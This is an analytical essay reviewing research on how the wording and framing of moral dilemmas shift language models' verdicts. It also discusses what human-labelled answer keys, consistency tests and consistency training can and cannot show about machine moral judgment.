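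The robbery case helps to distinguish between these explanations. The small models agreed 52% of the time that the repairman should rob the store. If they had ignored "not", they would also have agreed about half the time that he should not rob it, but they never did. The US commercial models agreed 40% of the time that he should rob it and 2% of the time that he should not. Yet they agreed every time with a third version, which said that he should not save his daughter if it meant robbing the store. It is hard to think of a moral view of robbery that would produce all three answers. The prompt didn't explain what "disagree" referred to, and some models may have used it to express disagreement with the robbery.

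The written explanations support this reading. Two trained annotators classified 198 responses and found that the explanation contradicted the stated decision in 13% of them, and in 32% of those from the small models. When Elkins and Chun used these classifications to estimate how often all 16 models really supported the act, they got 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not", a much smaller gap than the 53 points in the small models' forced choices. The sample is too small to establish the true gap, but most of the dramatic reversals seem to be failures to express a position rather than changes of position.

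Averages can also make models look more coherent than they are, because rejecting both proposals in one dilemma can offset accepting both in another. If a model always treats the two proposals as opposites, its agreement rates add up to 100%. For the US commercial models, the rates added up to 92% across all the dilemmas but only 42% for the robbery. In a medical dilemma, the commercial models agreed with "should" 41% of the time and with "should not" 93% of the time, a total of 134%.

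Consistent answers can also be misread as inconsistent. In a dilemma about a soldier ordered to fire on a building, the small models always agreed that he should fire and always disagreed that he should not. Elkins and Chun say the models were ignoring the negation, but by their own scoring a consistent model would answer this way.

They also set the temperature to zero for some of the models and found that sensitivity to the frame rose, which shows that random sampling wasn't causing the effect. But we should expect the measured effect to grow at temperature zero, because a model that slightly prefers one answer will then give it every time. The rise therefore doesn't show that sampling had been hiding a more serious problem.

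### Policies described as new or existing

ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (October 2026) describes an experiment in which Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović asked six chatbots about climate policy. In one version of a question, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot says no. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot says to keep it.

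The researchers wrote 24 basic scenarios that set emissions against animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom or equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented each policy once as new and once as existing, which produced 4,800 prompts per chatbot. The chatbots supported existing policies about 70% of the time and new ones about 34%, a gap of 36 points. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in answers. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

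Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026), which gives the paper's title as "Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice", reports that the models were 7.5 times more likely to recommend keeping the status quo. ScholarPeer explains that this figure is a ratio of odds. The models supported an existing policy 70% of the time and a new one 34% of the time, so support was roughly twice as likely for an existing policy. The odds of support were 70 to 30 and 34 to 66, and the first is about 4.5 times the second. The published 7.5 is presumably higher because the researchers compared odds within similar scenarios before averaging.

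"New" and "existing" may be more than frames. People may have made plans around an existing policy, and repealing it takes time and money. The fact that a government adopted it is also some evidence that it works. These are good reasons to require a stronger case for change, but they would need to be very strong to explain a gap of 36 points. Prompts in which the policy was adopted yesterday and would cost nothing to repeal could have tested this explanation.

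The result may also reflect two biases. *CogBias* (2026), a paper on cognitive biases in language models, distinguishes status quo bias, a preference for the current state of affairs, from omission bias, a tendency to judge harmful omissions less harshly than equally harmful actions. Keeping a policy preserves the status quo and requires no action, so either bias, or both, could explain the answers to the wind turbine questions. A better test would use a policy that expires unless the government renews it. A model with status quo bias would recommend renewing the policy, and one with omission bias would recommend letting it lapse.

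### Similarities to human framing effects

Models learn from text that people wrote, so we might expect them to reproduce human framing effects, and some early models did. Elkins and Chun cite a 2023 study by Binz and Schulz that found human-like framing effects in GPT-3. *A moral Turing test* reports that two versions of GPT-3.5 were, like people, less willing to sacrifice someone when the case involved direct personal harm. But the difference between personal and impersonal harm, like that between pushing a man and diverting a trolley, may be morally relevant rather than just a matter of framing. These models are also now mainly of historical interest.

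Some human tendencies appear to be stronger in language models. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, models were more likely than human participants to endorse doing nothing in moral dilemmas, even when acting might help more people. They did so whether or not the action broke a moral rule. The models also leaned toward answering "no", so rewording a question to swap the meanings of "yes" and "no" could change what they recommended.

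The preference for inaction clearly resembles omission bias in humans. The preference for "no" looks more like a habit in how the models answer questions, similar to the small models' rejection of both proposals in the negation experiment. People have such habits too, although participants in the survey on free will may have leaned toward agreeing instead.

We can't compare the size of the other effects with human ones. Elkins and Chun left testing their proposals on people to future work. Forum users had judged the posts in the Reddit experiment, but only in their original wording. Point-of-view edits to those posts flipped about a quarter of the models' verdicts, while switching between "you" and "John" in the trolley problem probably has no effect on people. This doesn't show that models are more sensitive to point of view, because the Reddit edits changed far more than one name.

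When a fifth of human participants change their verdict with the frame, the rest may be unaffected by it, but when a model changes its verdict on a case, everyone who asks about that case in the new wording is likely to get the new answer. A framing effect that would be unimportant in one adviser could therefore matter in a chatbot that millions of people consult.

### Asking models to think first

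Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In the negation experiment, a version of Grok 4.1 that did this was less sensitive to wording than one that did not. Across the four wordings of each dilemma, support for the act varied by an average of 20 points with reasoning and 47 points without it. But the confidence intervals for these two figures overlap, and some of the wordings differed by more than the word "not".

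Reasoning helped less with the Reddit stories. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude with extended thinking on the smaller set of stories. These models flipped 19.4% of their verdicts overall. That is not far below the rate for the ordinary models, whose verdicts differed across the three structured formats 22% to 28% of the time. QwQ-32B flipped most often, although its reasoning included frequent reconsideration.

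One explanation for the difference is that working through a sentence helps a model notice the word "not", whereas listing the reasons on both sides of a dilemma about blame may leave it just as evenly balanced. Consistent with this, when models rechecked their conclusions in all three formats, their verdicts agreed across formats only 38% of the time, compared with 76% when they never rechecked. Rechecking probably didn't cause the disagreement, since hard cases would lead to both. Telling philosophers to reflect on the trolley problem didn't make their judgments less sensitive to framing either.

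### A remedy that changes the model's internal state

Hwang, Kim and colleagues tested a more direct remedy in *Framing Matters* (May 2026). They created 24,070 scenarios about moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicting obligations, each with two options, then had language models rewrite them in three ways. One drew attention to values that favored the option the tested model had originally rejected. Another described the rejected option in terms of the near future and the chosen one in terms of the distant future. The third made the rejected option more vivid. All three were meant to change the model's choice, so the flip rates are higher than we should expect from frames chosen at random.

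The researchers tested three small models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) and compared the frames with ordinary paraphrases. The ranges in the table cover the three models.

| Frame | Flips after a paraphrase | Flips after framing |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 18–22% | 36–47% |
| Near or distant future | 16–23% | 23–38% |
| Vividness | 11–19% | 9–17% |

Vivid language had no more effect than a paraphrase. The value and time frames clearly had more, but their examples again raise the question of whether the rewritten texts are equivalent to the originals. One value frame described a post containing "harmful ideology" as a contested idea that raises an open debate, which leaves out the claim that the ideology is harmful. One time frame changed a community's "immediate needs" for food and shelter into "enduring needs". A government that has to choose between these needs could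 reasonably treat them differently. The model that checked the rewritten texts had instructions to treat a shift in timing as framing and not as a change of fact, so its high accuracy scores don't establish that the texts are equivalent.

Hwang and colleagues then tried to make the models more stable. Telling a model to evaluate the case objectively raised the overall flip rate to between 51% and 53%. A model that picked between two options at random would flip 50% of the time, so the instruction seems to have disrupted the answers in general. The researchers note that such prompts changed how the models responded to the original scenarios. Asking for reasoning before the decision also made the models less stable.

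Their own method, called VALIGN, begins with a system prompt that tells the model to set aside urgency, vividness and emotional pull and let its core values guide it. It then alters the hidden state, the long list of numbers that represents the text at a given stage of the model's processing. The researchers ask the model what values it uses to make decisions, and record the direction in which this question moves the hidden state. They also find the four directions in which it moves most when a text becomes more vivid or shifts between the near and distant future. When the model judges a new case, they add the first direction and remove the other four:

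**h**\* = **h** + α**w**

**h**′ = **h**\* − Σ(**h**\* · **v**ᵢ)**v**ᵢ

Here **h** is the original hidden state, **w** is the value direction, α is how strongly to apply it, and the **v**ᵢ are the four directions associated with the frames. The second line subtracts the part of the state along those four directions, so the final state **h**′ no longer varies along them.

VALIGN reduced the overall flip rate from 28.6% to 13.2% for Llama, from 32.3% to 21.1% for Qwen, and from 21.9% to 18.2% for Mistral. A similar instruction in the system prompt, without any changes to the hidden state, reduced the rate by about 8 percentage points for Llama, 10 for Qwen and 1 for Mistral. It was less reliable when the researchers put it before or after the scenario. The position of an instruction can also affect the verdict itself.

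The remedy would be more useful if it worked on kinds of frame its designers had not anticipated. The best evidence that it might comes from value frames, which the researchers did not use to find the four directions they removed. The flip rate under these frames fell from 39.9% to 12.8% for Llama, but only from 36.3% to 31.5% for Mistral. Llama's improvement came from the system prompt and the value direction. Removing the four directions did not contribute, since the rate was 11.9% without that step.

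On the other frames, using those two parts alone increased the framing effect. When the researchers left out the removal step, the share of decisions Llama flipped rose from 30.2% with no remedy to 45.6% under the time frames, and from 17.4% to 32.5% for vividness. Steering a model toward its stated values can therefore make it more sensitive to a frame unless someone has identified that frame and removed its influence. Hwang and colleagues report that VALIGN also works on larger models and when several frames appear together, but combining familiar frames is an easier test than introducing a new one.

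Anyone who wants to remove a framing effect has to decide whether the model would be better without it. A low flip rate doesn't show that a model is better, because a model that always chose the first option would never flip. Training a model to be consistent has the same problem. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that developers have to choose which biases to keep, since people's mental shortcuts often serve them well. Similarly, Anthropocene Magazine reports that Wynes and his colleagues don't want developers to eliminate the bias they found, because a preference for the status quo is sometimes beneficial. They recommend that people who ask chatbots about climate policy be aware of the bias and write their prompts to account for it.

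## Human answers as the standard for machine moral judgments

A perfectly consistent model could still be wrong. Since nobody has an answer key for moral questions, developers often compare a model's verdicts with people's. They write a set of cases, ask several people to judge each one, and treat the majority verdict as the correct answer, or label. The model's score is the share of cases in which its verdict matches the label. Developers can also train a model on the labels so that its verdicts match them more often.

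The label depends on the wording the raters read. Suppose two developers each write a test question about the disease problem, and their raters answer as Tversky and Kahneman's students did. One developer states the outcomes as numbers of survivors, and 72% of raters choose the sure program, so the label is "sure program". The other states them as numbers of deaths, and 78% choose the gamble, so the label is "gamble". As in the drug survey, recruiting more raters wouldn't show which wording was at fault.

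If a test includes both versions, a model has to choose the sure program in one and the gamble in the other to get full marks. A model that gives the same answer to both, as invariance requires, is always marked wrong on one of them. Training on these labels would therefore teach a model to reproduce the human framing effect.

Developers also have to decide whether raters should judge a human's action or a machine's. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) says that much research assumes a machine should do what people would do in its place, but that people don't always judge humans and AI systems identically. Raters who say what a doctor should do might want something else from a machine doing the same job. This difference may be morally relevant, so it is safest to ask raters about the machine.

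### Repeated answers about who gets a kidney

The same rater may label the same facts differently on different occasions. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people to choose between two patients who both need the only available kidney. Researchers have used answers to such questions to design tie-breaking rules for kidney exchange programs.

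Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how many people depended on them. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, but the order of the patients and their features varied so that people would be less likely to recognize them. The team recruited 30 people for one study and analyzed answers from the 19 who gave at least 300. For another study, it recruited 82 people and analyzed answers from the 52 who met the same threshold.

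When almost everyone agreed about a pair, individuals also gave the same answer about 99% of the time. On the four pairs that divided people, between 10% and 14% of answers differed from the person's usual choice. This measure makes people look steadier than a flip rate would, which is how often two answers from the same person differ. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time has a flip rate of about 24% (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The average flip rate for the larger study works out lower, at roughly 20%, because some participants hardly ever wavered and others did so constantly. That is somewhat above the share of verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas that reversed after a week.

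People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, and they wavered most when their other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. Carelessness therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason they wavered. The order of the patients and features may also have mattered, but it changed from one occasion to the next, so these figures can't separate its effect from ordinary fluctuation.

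A majority label can hide a near-even split. For one pair of patients, 52.9% of answers across all sessions favored one patient, so majority labeling would make that patient the correct choice. With 52 participants, chance could easily produce this result if people were evenly split. A larger sample could establish which patient people slightly favored, but a model that chose the other would still be scored as wrong.

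Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. When people saw the same pair again, on average 6% to 20% of their answers differed from their usual choice, depending on the pair. The team also trained a separate model to predict each participant's answers. The models made more errors on the least consistent participants than on the most consistent, and for one type of model the gap was 16 percentage points. A low score may therefore mean that the model is poor or that the person keeps changing their mind.

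Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations, both of which predict the same choices. People may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, in which case a developer should prefer their earlier answers, or they may have been working out what they cared about, in which case the later answers are better.

Machines can also influence the human answers that developers use to judge them. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues gave people a randomly chosen assessment of their moral outlook before they made 20 decisions about which patients should get a kidney. Participants told by a supposed AI that they would care more about life expectancy then favored patients who were expected to live longer. If developers collect labels from people who regularly consult chatbots, those labels might partly reflect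 the chatbots' answers.

### What a forced choice hides

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, presented at the FAccT conference in June 2026, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people on similar choices. In one experiment, they gave each model 14 pairs of patients from an earlier study of people, repeating the whole set 60 times. The models, which included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

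Most models agreed with the human majority in favoring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They agreed less about dependents. When two patients differed only in their number of dependents, people usually favored the one with more, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favored the one with fewer. The models' answers also varied much less than people's. About 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of answers from eight of the models.

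Dickerson and colleagues see this as a failure to represent human disagreement. But the comparison is uneven, because many people answered once each while one model answered many times. A single person who answered the same question 60 times would also repeat themselves a lot, as Boerstler and colleagues found. The concern about deployment is still reasonable, because a hospital that replaced a varied group of decision-makers with one model would lose that variety.

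The researchers also let the models flip a coin between the patients instead of choosing one. People in earlier studies often took this option, but Hosseini says in a Penn State news article by Fetzer (2026), also called *Who gets the kidney?*, that the models almost never did. He suggests that people may flip a coin because they don't want to be responsible for the outcome. They might also think that the patients have equal claims, or be unable to compare them. *Indecision Modeling (2020)* argues that answers that always name one option can't accurately represent what people value, because indecision is common and meaningful.

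Training can make models flip a coin, but not always in the cases where people do. Dickerson and colleagues trained four models on 3,960 answers from 132 people, who could choose either patient or flip a coin. The most accurate model matched 45% of people's answers before training and 66% afterward. But when the trained models flipped, the person had usually chosen a patient, and the models missed more than three-quarters of people's coin flips. Some of these errors were unavoidable because the models' input described only the patients, not the person answering.

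Forcing a choice can also make a framing effect look like a change of opinion. Suppose that 35 out of 100 people favor patient A, 30 favor patient B, and 35 would rather flip a coin. If everyone must choose a patient, a wording that tips all the undecided people toward A gives 70 to 30 for A, and one that tips them all toward B gives 65 to 35 for B. The majority label reverses even though nobody with a definite opinion has changed it. If people could choose the coin flip, both wordings might produce the original split of 35, 30 and 35.

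A forced choice also prevents people from saying a feature is irrelevant. In nine of the 14 pairs, the patients differed in only one respect. Someone who thinks having dependents shouldn't affect who gets a kidney still has to pick a patient, and the researcher will record that choice as a preference about dependents.

### The Moral Machine dispute

This problem was central to a dispute about self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website that asked people what a car should do when it can't avoid killing someone, and that collected about 40 million decisions. In each case, users chose between two accidents whose potential victims differed in age, sex, fitness, social status or other features. The team used these choices to estimate how much each feature mattered, and concluded that people favored sparing the young, women and people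 of higher status, among others.

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that the website gave people no way to ask for equal treatment. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two versions of a simpler survey. In the version that made people choose whether cars should save men or women, 87.7% chose women. In the version that also let people answer that cars should treat men and women equally, 97.9% chose that answer.

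These figures are compatible, because someone who wants cars to ignore sex may still pick the woman for a very weak reason when forced to choose, and a forced choice records that in the same way as a firm conviction. But a developer who used the majority answer as the label would build either a car that always saved women or one that ignored sex, depending on which question people were asked.

Adding an option changes the question as well as its presentation, so the difference between 87.7% and 97.9% isn't purely a framing effect. However, the new option's wording is a frame. In a reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues noted that the other two options mentioned killing while the equal-treatment option did not. They suggested that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would be an equally valid description of that option.

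Bigman and Gray had already tried a wording between these two, in which the car decides "who to save and who to kill" without considering personal features. With this wording, 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore sex, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% social status. But Awad and colleagues calculated that on half of the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than before. For example, 53.1% now favored sparing people who obey the law over people who break it.

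Awad and colleagues also reported answers from 585,531 website users who set a slider for each feature, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The midpoint was the most common setting for sex, fitness and social status. For status, this contradicted what users' choices between accidents suggested. But users still showed a strong preference for saving the young on the sliders, whereas about 80% of people in Bigman and Gray's main survey wanted cars to treat children and the elderly equally.

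Each slider introduced its own frame by starting at an estimate of the user's preference based on their earlier choices. For at least one feature, about two-thirds of the users left the slider where it was. The results were similar among users who had moved it, although the starting point could have influenced them too.

The evidence that people want sex ignored is fairly strong, since they supported this in two differently worded surveys and on the sliders. On age, the methods disagree, and it is unclear which one a car manufacturer should rely on. Awad and colleagues acknowledged that the methods might measure one stable set of preferences in different ways, or draw out different parts of preferences that are inconsistent and not yet settled.

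### Why behavior can't separate values from biases

More data of the same kind wouldn't settle such questions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general result about attempts to work out what people want from what they do. They describe a person with two functions. The reward function, *R*, represents how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner, *p*, turns those values into behavior and includes all of the person's biases. If π is the person's behavior, then

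*p*(*R*) = π

An observer sees only a person's behavior, π, and has to infer both their planner, *p*, and their reward function, *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because we can always imagine a planner that produces π whatever the person values. The result holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching them for longer wouldn't help.

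Suppose Carla chooses the sure program whenever the disease problem describes outcomes by the number of survivors, and the gamble whenever it describes them by the number of deaths. The table lists some explanations that fit all her choices.

| What Carla values | How she chooses | What a machine should choose to serve her values |
|---|---|---|
| Saving some people for certain | Talk of deaths misleads her | The sure program in both versions |
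| Giving all 600 people the same fate | Talk of survivors misleads her | The gamble in both versions |
| Saving some people for certain, unless the text says that others will certainly die | She makes no mistakes | The sure program or the gamble, depending on the wording |
| Neither program more than the other | She follows the wording | Either program |
| The opposite of whatever she chooses | She always gets it backward | The gamble for survivors, the sure program for deaths |

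If either of the top two rows is correct, Carla has a bias, and a machine that copied her answers would repeat her mistake. If the third row is correct, the wording is part of what she cares about, and a machine that adjusted her answers to remove its effect would be overruling her values.

The last row is absurd, but her choices can't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner −*p* as the one that treats any set of values as if it were the opposite set, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Reversing both the values and the planner then leaves the behavior unchanged:

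−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Carla's values and their exact opposite are about equally simple by this measure. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as that a person values nothing and acts by rote, or that whatever they do is exactly what they value. An observer who adopted the second would never count a framing effect as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that any sensible account of human values and biases must be much more complex than these.

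In everyday life, people recognize each other's mistakes and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions that they can't have learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about what others are likely to value and what counts as reasonable behavior. One such assumption is that nobody cares about the wording of a problem for its own sake. This assumption rules out the third explanation of Carla's choices but not the first two.

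We could ask Carla which program she really prefers, but her answer would be another piece of behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. Relying on her answer means assuming that what she says after thinking about the problem is a better guide to her values than what she chose. That assumption is sensible, but it doesn't come from her choices.

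In the disease problem, it is easy to dismiss the idea that the wording matters. But when someone judges taking a drowning person's life preserver more harshly than declining to offer one's own, an observer could call the difference either omission bias or a moral belief. A developer who trained a model not to make this distinction would be taking sides in a moral dispute.

### Correcting the answers

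One response is to align machines with the judgments people would make if they were informed and free of bias. Keswani, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues propose that developers take account of changes in people's judgments that come from new values or better reasoning, but ignore those caused by tiredness, inattention or cognitive bias.

This is easiest for ignorance. If a rater thinks a patient will gain 5 years of life when the text says 20, a developer can point out the mistake and ask again.

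Correcting for framing is harder, because developers don't know which wording to correct toward. Giving different raters different versions is more useful for showing that a label is unreliable than for fixing it, because the label would then depend on the mix, as the average did in the drug survey. Going by the students' answers to the disease problem, if half of the raters read about survivors and half about deaths, 47% would choose the sure program, so the label would be "gamble". If 60% read about survivors, 52% would choose the sure program, and that would become the label.

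Developers could also study how people reach their decisions. Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built models of kidney decisions that imitate the steps people take to process information. These models predicted choices at least as well as earlier models did. They might show that someone has started to ignore most of a patient's features. But a developer would still have to decide whether that person was taking a shortcut or had concluded that the features were irrelevant.

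Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone don't show why someone changed their mind, and they recommend asking people for their reasons. This would help when a rater says they were tired, but it would help less with framing effects, because people rarely know that the wording influenced them.

Developers may also use correction to get the answers they want. Someone who thinks cars should ignore age could dismiss the preference for saving children as a bias, and someone who disagrees could say the same about the preference for equal treatment. Developers could reduce this risk by publishing their correction rules before they collect answers, then publishing the results both with and without correction.

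### Keeping the full spread of answers

Another proposal, from Dickerson and colleagues, is that when there is no single correct answer, a model should represent the range of judgments people find plausible, including their disagreement and indecision, rather than a single answer. If 60% of people favor one patient, 25% favor the other and 15% would flip a coin, the label would consist of all three figures. A model that predicted 90%, 10% and 0% would lose marks, even though it identified the most popular answer.

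A label that gives the distribution of answers keeps information that a majority label throws away, and it would show users when a verdict is contested. But it doesn't remove the effect of the frame. With an even mix of the two wordings, the label for the disease problem would be 47% for the sure program and 53% for the gamble. People would seem almost evenly divided, although much of the split comes from the wording. Developers would do better to publish a separate distribution for each wording, so that users could see both how much people disagree when they read the same wording and how much the answers differ between wordings.

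A distribution from a single round of answers also doesn't show how settled people's opinions are. An even split could mean that half of the raters always choose patient A and the other half always choose B, or that every rater is undecided and answers differently from day to day. A hospital might hold a public debate in the first case and use a lottery in the second. Researchers would have to ask the same people more than once to distinguish the two cases, as Boerstler and colleagues did.

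A machine that has to act can't just report the distribution of people's answers, because only one patient can receive the kidney. If it always chose the more popular patient, it would be using the majority label again. If it chose at random in proportion to people's answers, it would sometimes give the kidney to a patient whom most people thought should not get it, and it would treat identical pairs of patients differently. Some people would consider a lottery fair when the claims are close, but few would accept one that gave a patient a 10% chance only because 10% of raters were careless or prejudiced. The distribution is therefore better suited to a machine that advises people than to one that decides for them.

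## Testing machine moral judgments without an answer key

Developers who don't trust human answers as an answer key can still write pairs of equivalent cases and count how often a model's verdict flips within a pair, without knowing which verdict is right.

### What a count of flips proves

Suppose a developer writes 100 such pairs, each about an act that is either permissible or wrong, and collects 200 answers from each of three models. Model A flips on 20 pairs and model B on 2. Model C calls every act permissible, so it never flips. If every case has one right answer, each pair with a flip contains exactly one wrong answer, as it did for people, while each pair without a flip contains either no wrong answers or two.

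| Model | Pairs that flip | Fewest possible wrong answers | Most possible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 180 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 198 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 200 |

The flips prove that model A makes at least 20 mistakes, but the table doesn't show that model B is right more often. A model that flips less has more pairs in which both answers could be right or both could be wrong, so its possible number of errors covers a wider range. If 60 of the 100 acts are morally wrong, model C gives 120 incorrect answers and still gets a perfect consistency score.

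Consistency does reduce errors if nothing else changes. If a model flips on *f* pairs and is right about a share *a* of the others, then

wrong answers = *f* + 2(100 − *f*)(1 − *a*)

If A and B each judge 90% of the pairs on which they don't flip correctly, A gives 36 wrong answers and B gives about 22. The model with fewer flips makes fewer mistakes whenever *a*, the share of those pairs judged correctly, is the same for both and greater than one half. But nobody can measure *a* without an answer key. If B judges only 80% of those pairs correctly, perhaps because its training made it more consistent but less discerning, it gives about 41 wrong answers and is worse than A.

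Some consistency tests are too small to reliably measure how often a model changes its judgment when a case is reworded. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) uses 100 scenarios, but only 20 test consistency between paraphrases, made up of 10 cases in two wordings each. A model that would change its judgment on a quarter of all such pairs has about a 6% chance of giving consistent judgments on all ten.

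A model can also be stable because it ignores good reasons. In *do language models have consistent moral views*, an informal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the author challenged several models' verdicts with arguments. Mistral never changed its answers, which the author says doesn't necessarily make it more principled. Qwen changed its answers most, usually after stronger arguments. Unlike a frame, an argument can provide a reason to change one's mind, so Qwen's record might be the better one.

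Developers can test for this by changing a detail that should matter and checking whether the verdict changes. Model C would fail this test because it never changes its verdict. In *Nature* in 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, proposed testing models with both morally relevant and irrelevant changes. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university, uses lying to a spouse as an example. This is usually wrong, but not when the lie protects a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday.

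But a model that always gave the opposite of the right verdict would pass both tests. It would give the same verdict on equivalent versions and change its verdict whenever the right answer changed. To catch this model, developers have to specify which way the verdict should change. That is easy for the surprise party, but for the doctrine of double effect, people disagree about whether the verdict should change at all.

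### Training a model to be consistent

If developers can measure flips, they can also try to train them away. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) rewarded a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, for arguing well about moral dilemmas. They expected a model that argued better to judge better too.

The researchers took the dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model expressed each dilemma as two conflicting duties in logical notation, and a program checked whether it was possible to fulfill either duty but not both. Of 185 dilemmas, 156 passed. They paired each passing dilemma with five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, which made 780 prompts.

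For each prompt, Gemma wrote eight arguments from the standpoint of the assigned theory. The same model then judged each of the 28 possible pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time. If it picked a different winner after the reversal, the pair counted as a tie. Training then made the model more likely to write arguments like the winners. No one checked whether the arguments' conclusions were right.

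Gemma was a reasonable judge of arguments by human standards. The researchers gave it 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated, showing it each pair in both orders. It preferred the same argument both times for about two-thirds of the pairs, and in 78.5% of those cases it chose the one that people had rated higher.

The researchers then tested the model on moral questions it had not seen in training. They also tested the untrained model with four carefully chosen examples of good answers in its prompt. The table shows the results.

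| What the model did | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sided with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Identified the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | – |

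The first row comes from dilemmas in which it is unclear what to do, and the next three from 1,391 posts asking for everyday advice. Training halved the flips caused by reordering and made the advice more direct. It barely changed how often the model sided with the person telling the story. It also made the model somewhat more likely to accept a user's assumptions and slightly worse at interpreting fables. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that a model can become more consistent under reordering without getting better at moral judgment.

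Training may have reduced the effect of reordering the options by less than the drop in flip rate suggests. Some of the flips before training were probably random variation. A model that becomes more decisive answers less randomly, so its flip rate can fall even if the order of the options influences it as much as before.

The rise in accepted framing is small, and the 5.2% and 7.5% are the models' scores for their own replies. A larger model that scored the same replies also found an increase, of 4.3 percentage points, but it rated 54.3% of the replies before training as accepting the user's framing. The estimate of how common acceptance is therefore depends heavily on which model does the scoring.

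The fables are weak evidence about moral judgment. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues use them because each fable has an agreed moral, which makes the answers easy to score. But someone can identify a fable's intended lesson and still disagree with it, so the drop from 56.5% to 53.4% may only show that the model became slightly worse at understanding the fables.

The second row is more informative. A model that sides with the narrator whichever person tells the story is inconsistent, unless neither person was at fault. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues count this as a failure of validity, but it is also a framing effect. The clearest finding is therefore that a model can become much more consistent under one kind of frame and hardly any more consistent under another. The improvement also didn't carry over to the model's other role in the experiment, comparing pairs of arguments. The order of the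 arguments changed the trained model's preference 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to accept whatever the user has assumed, because that is the easiest way to reach one. The results for the four examples fit this explanation. The examples produced the fewest flips and the most direct advice, but they also made the model accept the user's framing in 29% of its replies. The researchers have not tested the explanation directly, and they trained only one small model, once in each configuration. Still, two variants of the training, one with invented dilemmas and one that also rewarded the model's hidden reasoning, reduced reordering flips about as much as the main version and left the model more inclined to side with the narrator.

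If larger models behave like the trained model, a consistency test could make a moral adviser look safer than it is. The trained model used words like "must" and "should" much more often, and it gave the same verdict when the options were swapped. Users would probably find that reassuring, even though the verdict might rest on a false assumption they had made.

### Scoring the reasoning

Another approach is to grade a model's reasons instead of its verdict. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue for assessing whether a model's moral judgments are reasonable and consistent instead of scoring them against ground truth. Graders then need some way to decide what good moral reasoning contains.

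Haas and colleagues define moral competence as reasoning that responds to morally relevant considerations and ignores the rest. They distinguish it from moral performance, which is only producing acceptable answers. A model may perform well because its training data included the standard test questions and commentary on them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarizes their worry as a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. Haas and colleagues therefore want tests to use unfamiliar cases and to vary the wording, the format, and both relevant and irrelevant details.

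Some researchers acknowledge that morality varies between cultures and don't claim to have a standard that everyone accepts. They suggest that a global project may have to develop separate tests for different cultures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how one model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. A model that reasons well from each of them may still give inconsistent advice.

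*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's moral competence into five abilities: identifying the relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter, combining them into a judgment, and recognizing when it needs more information. Identifying features is probably the least contested of these. People with different moral views usually disagree about how to weigh the features.

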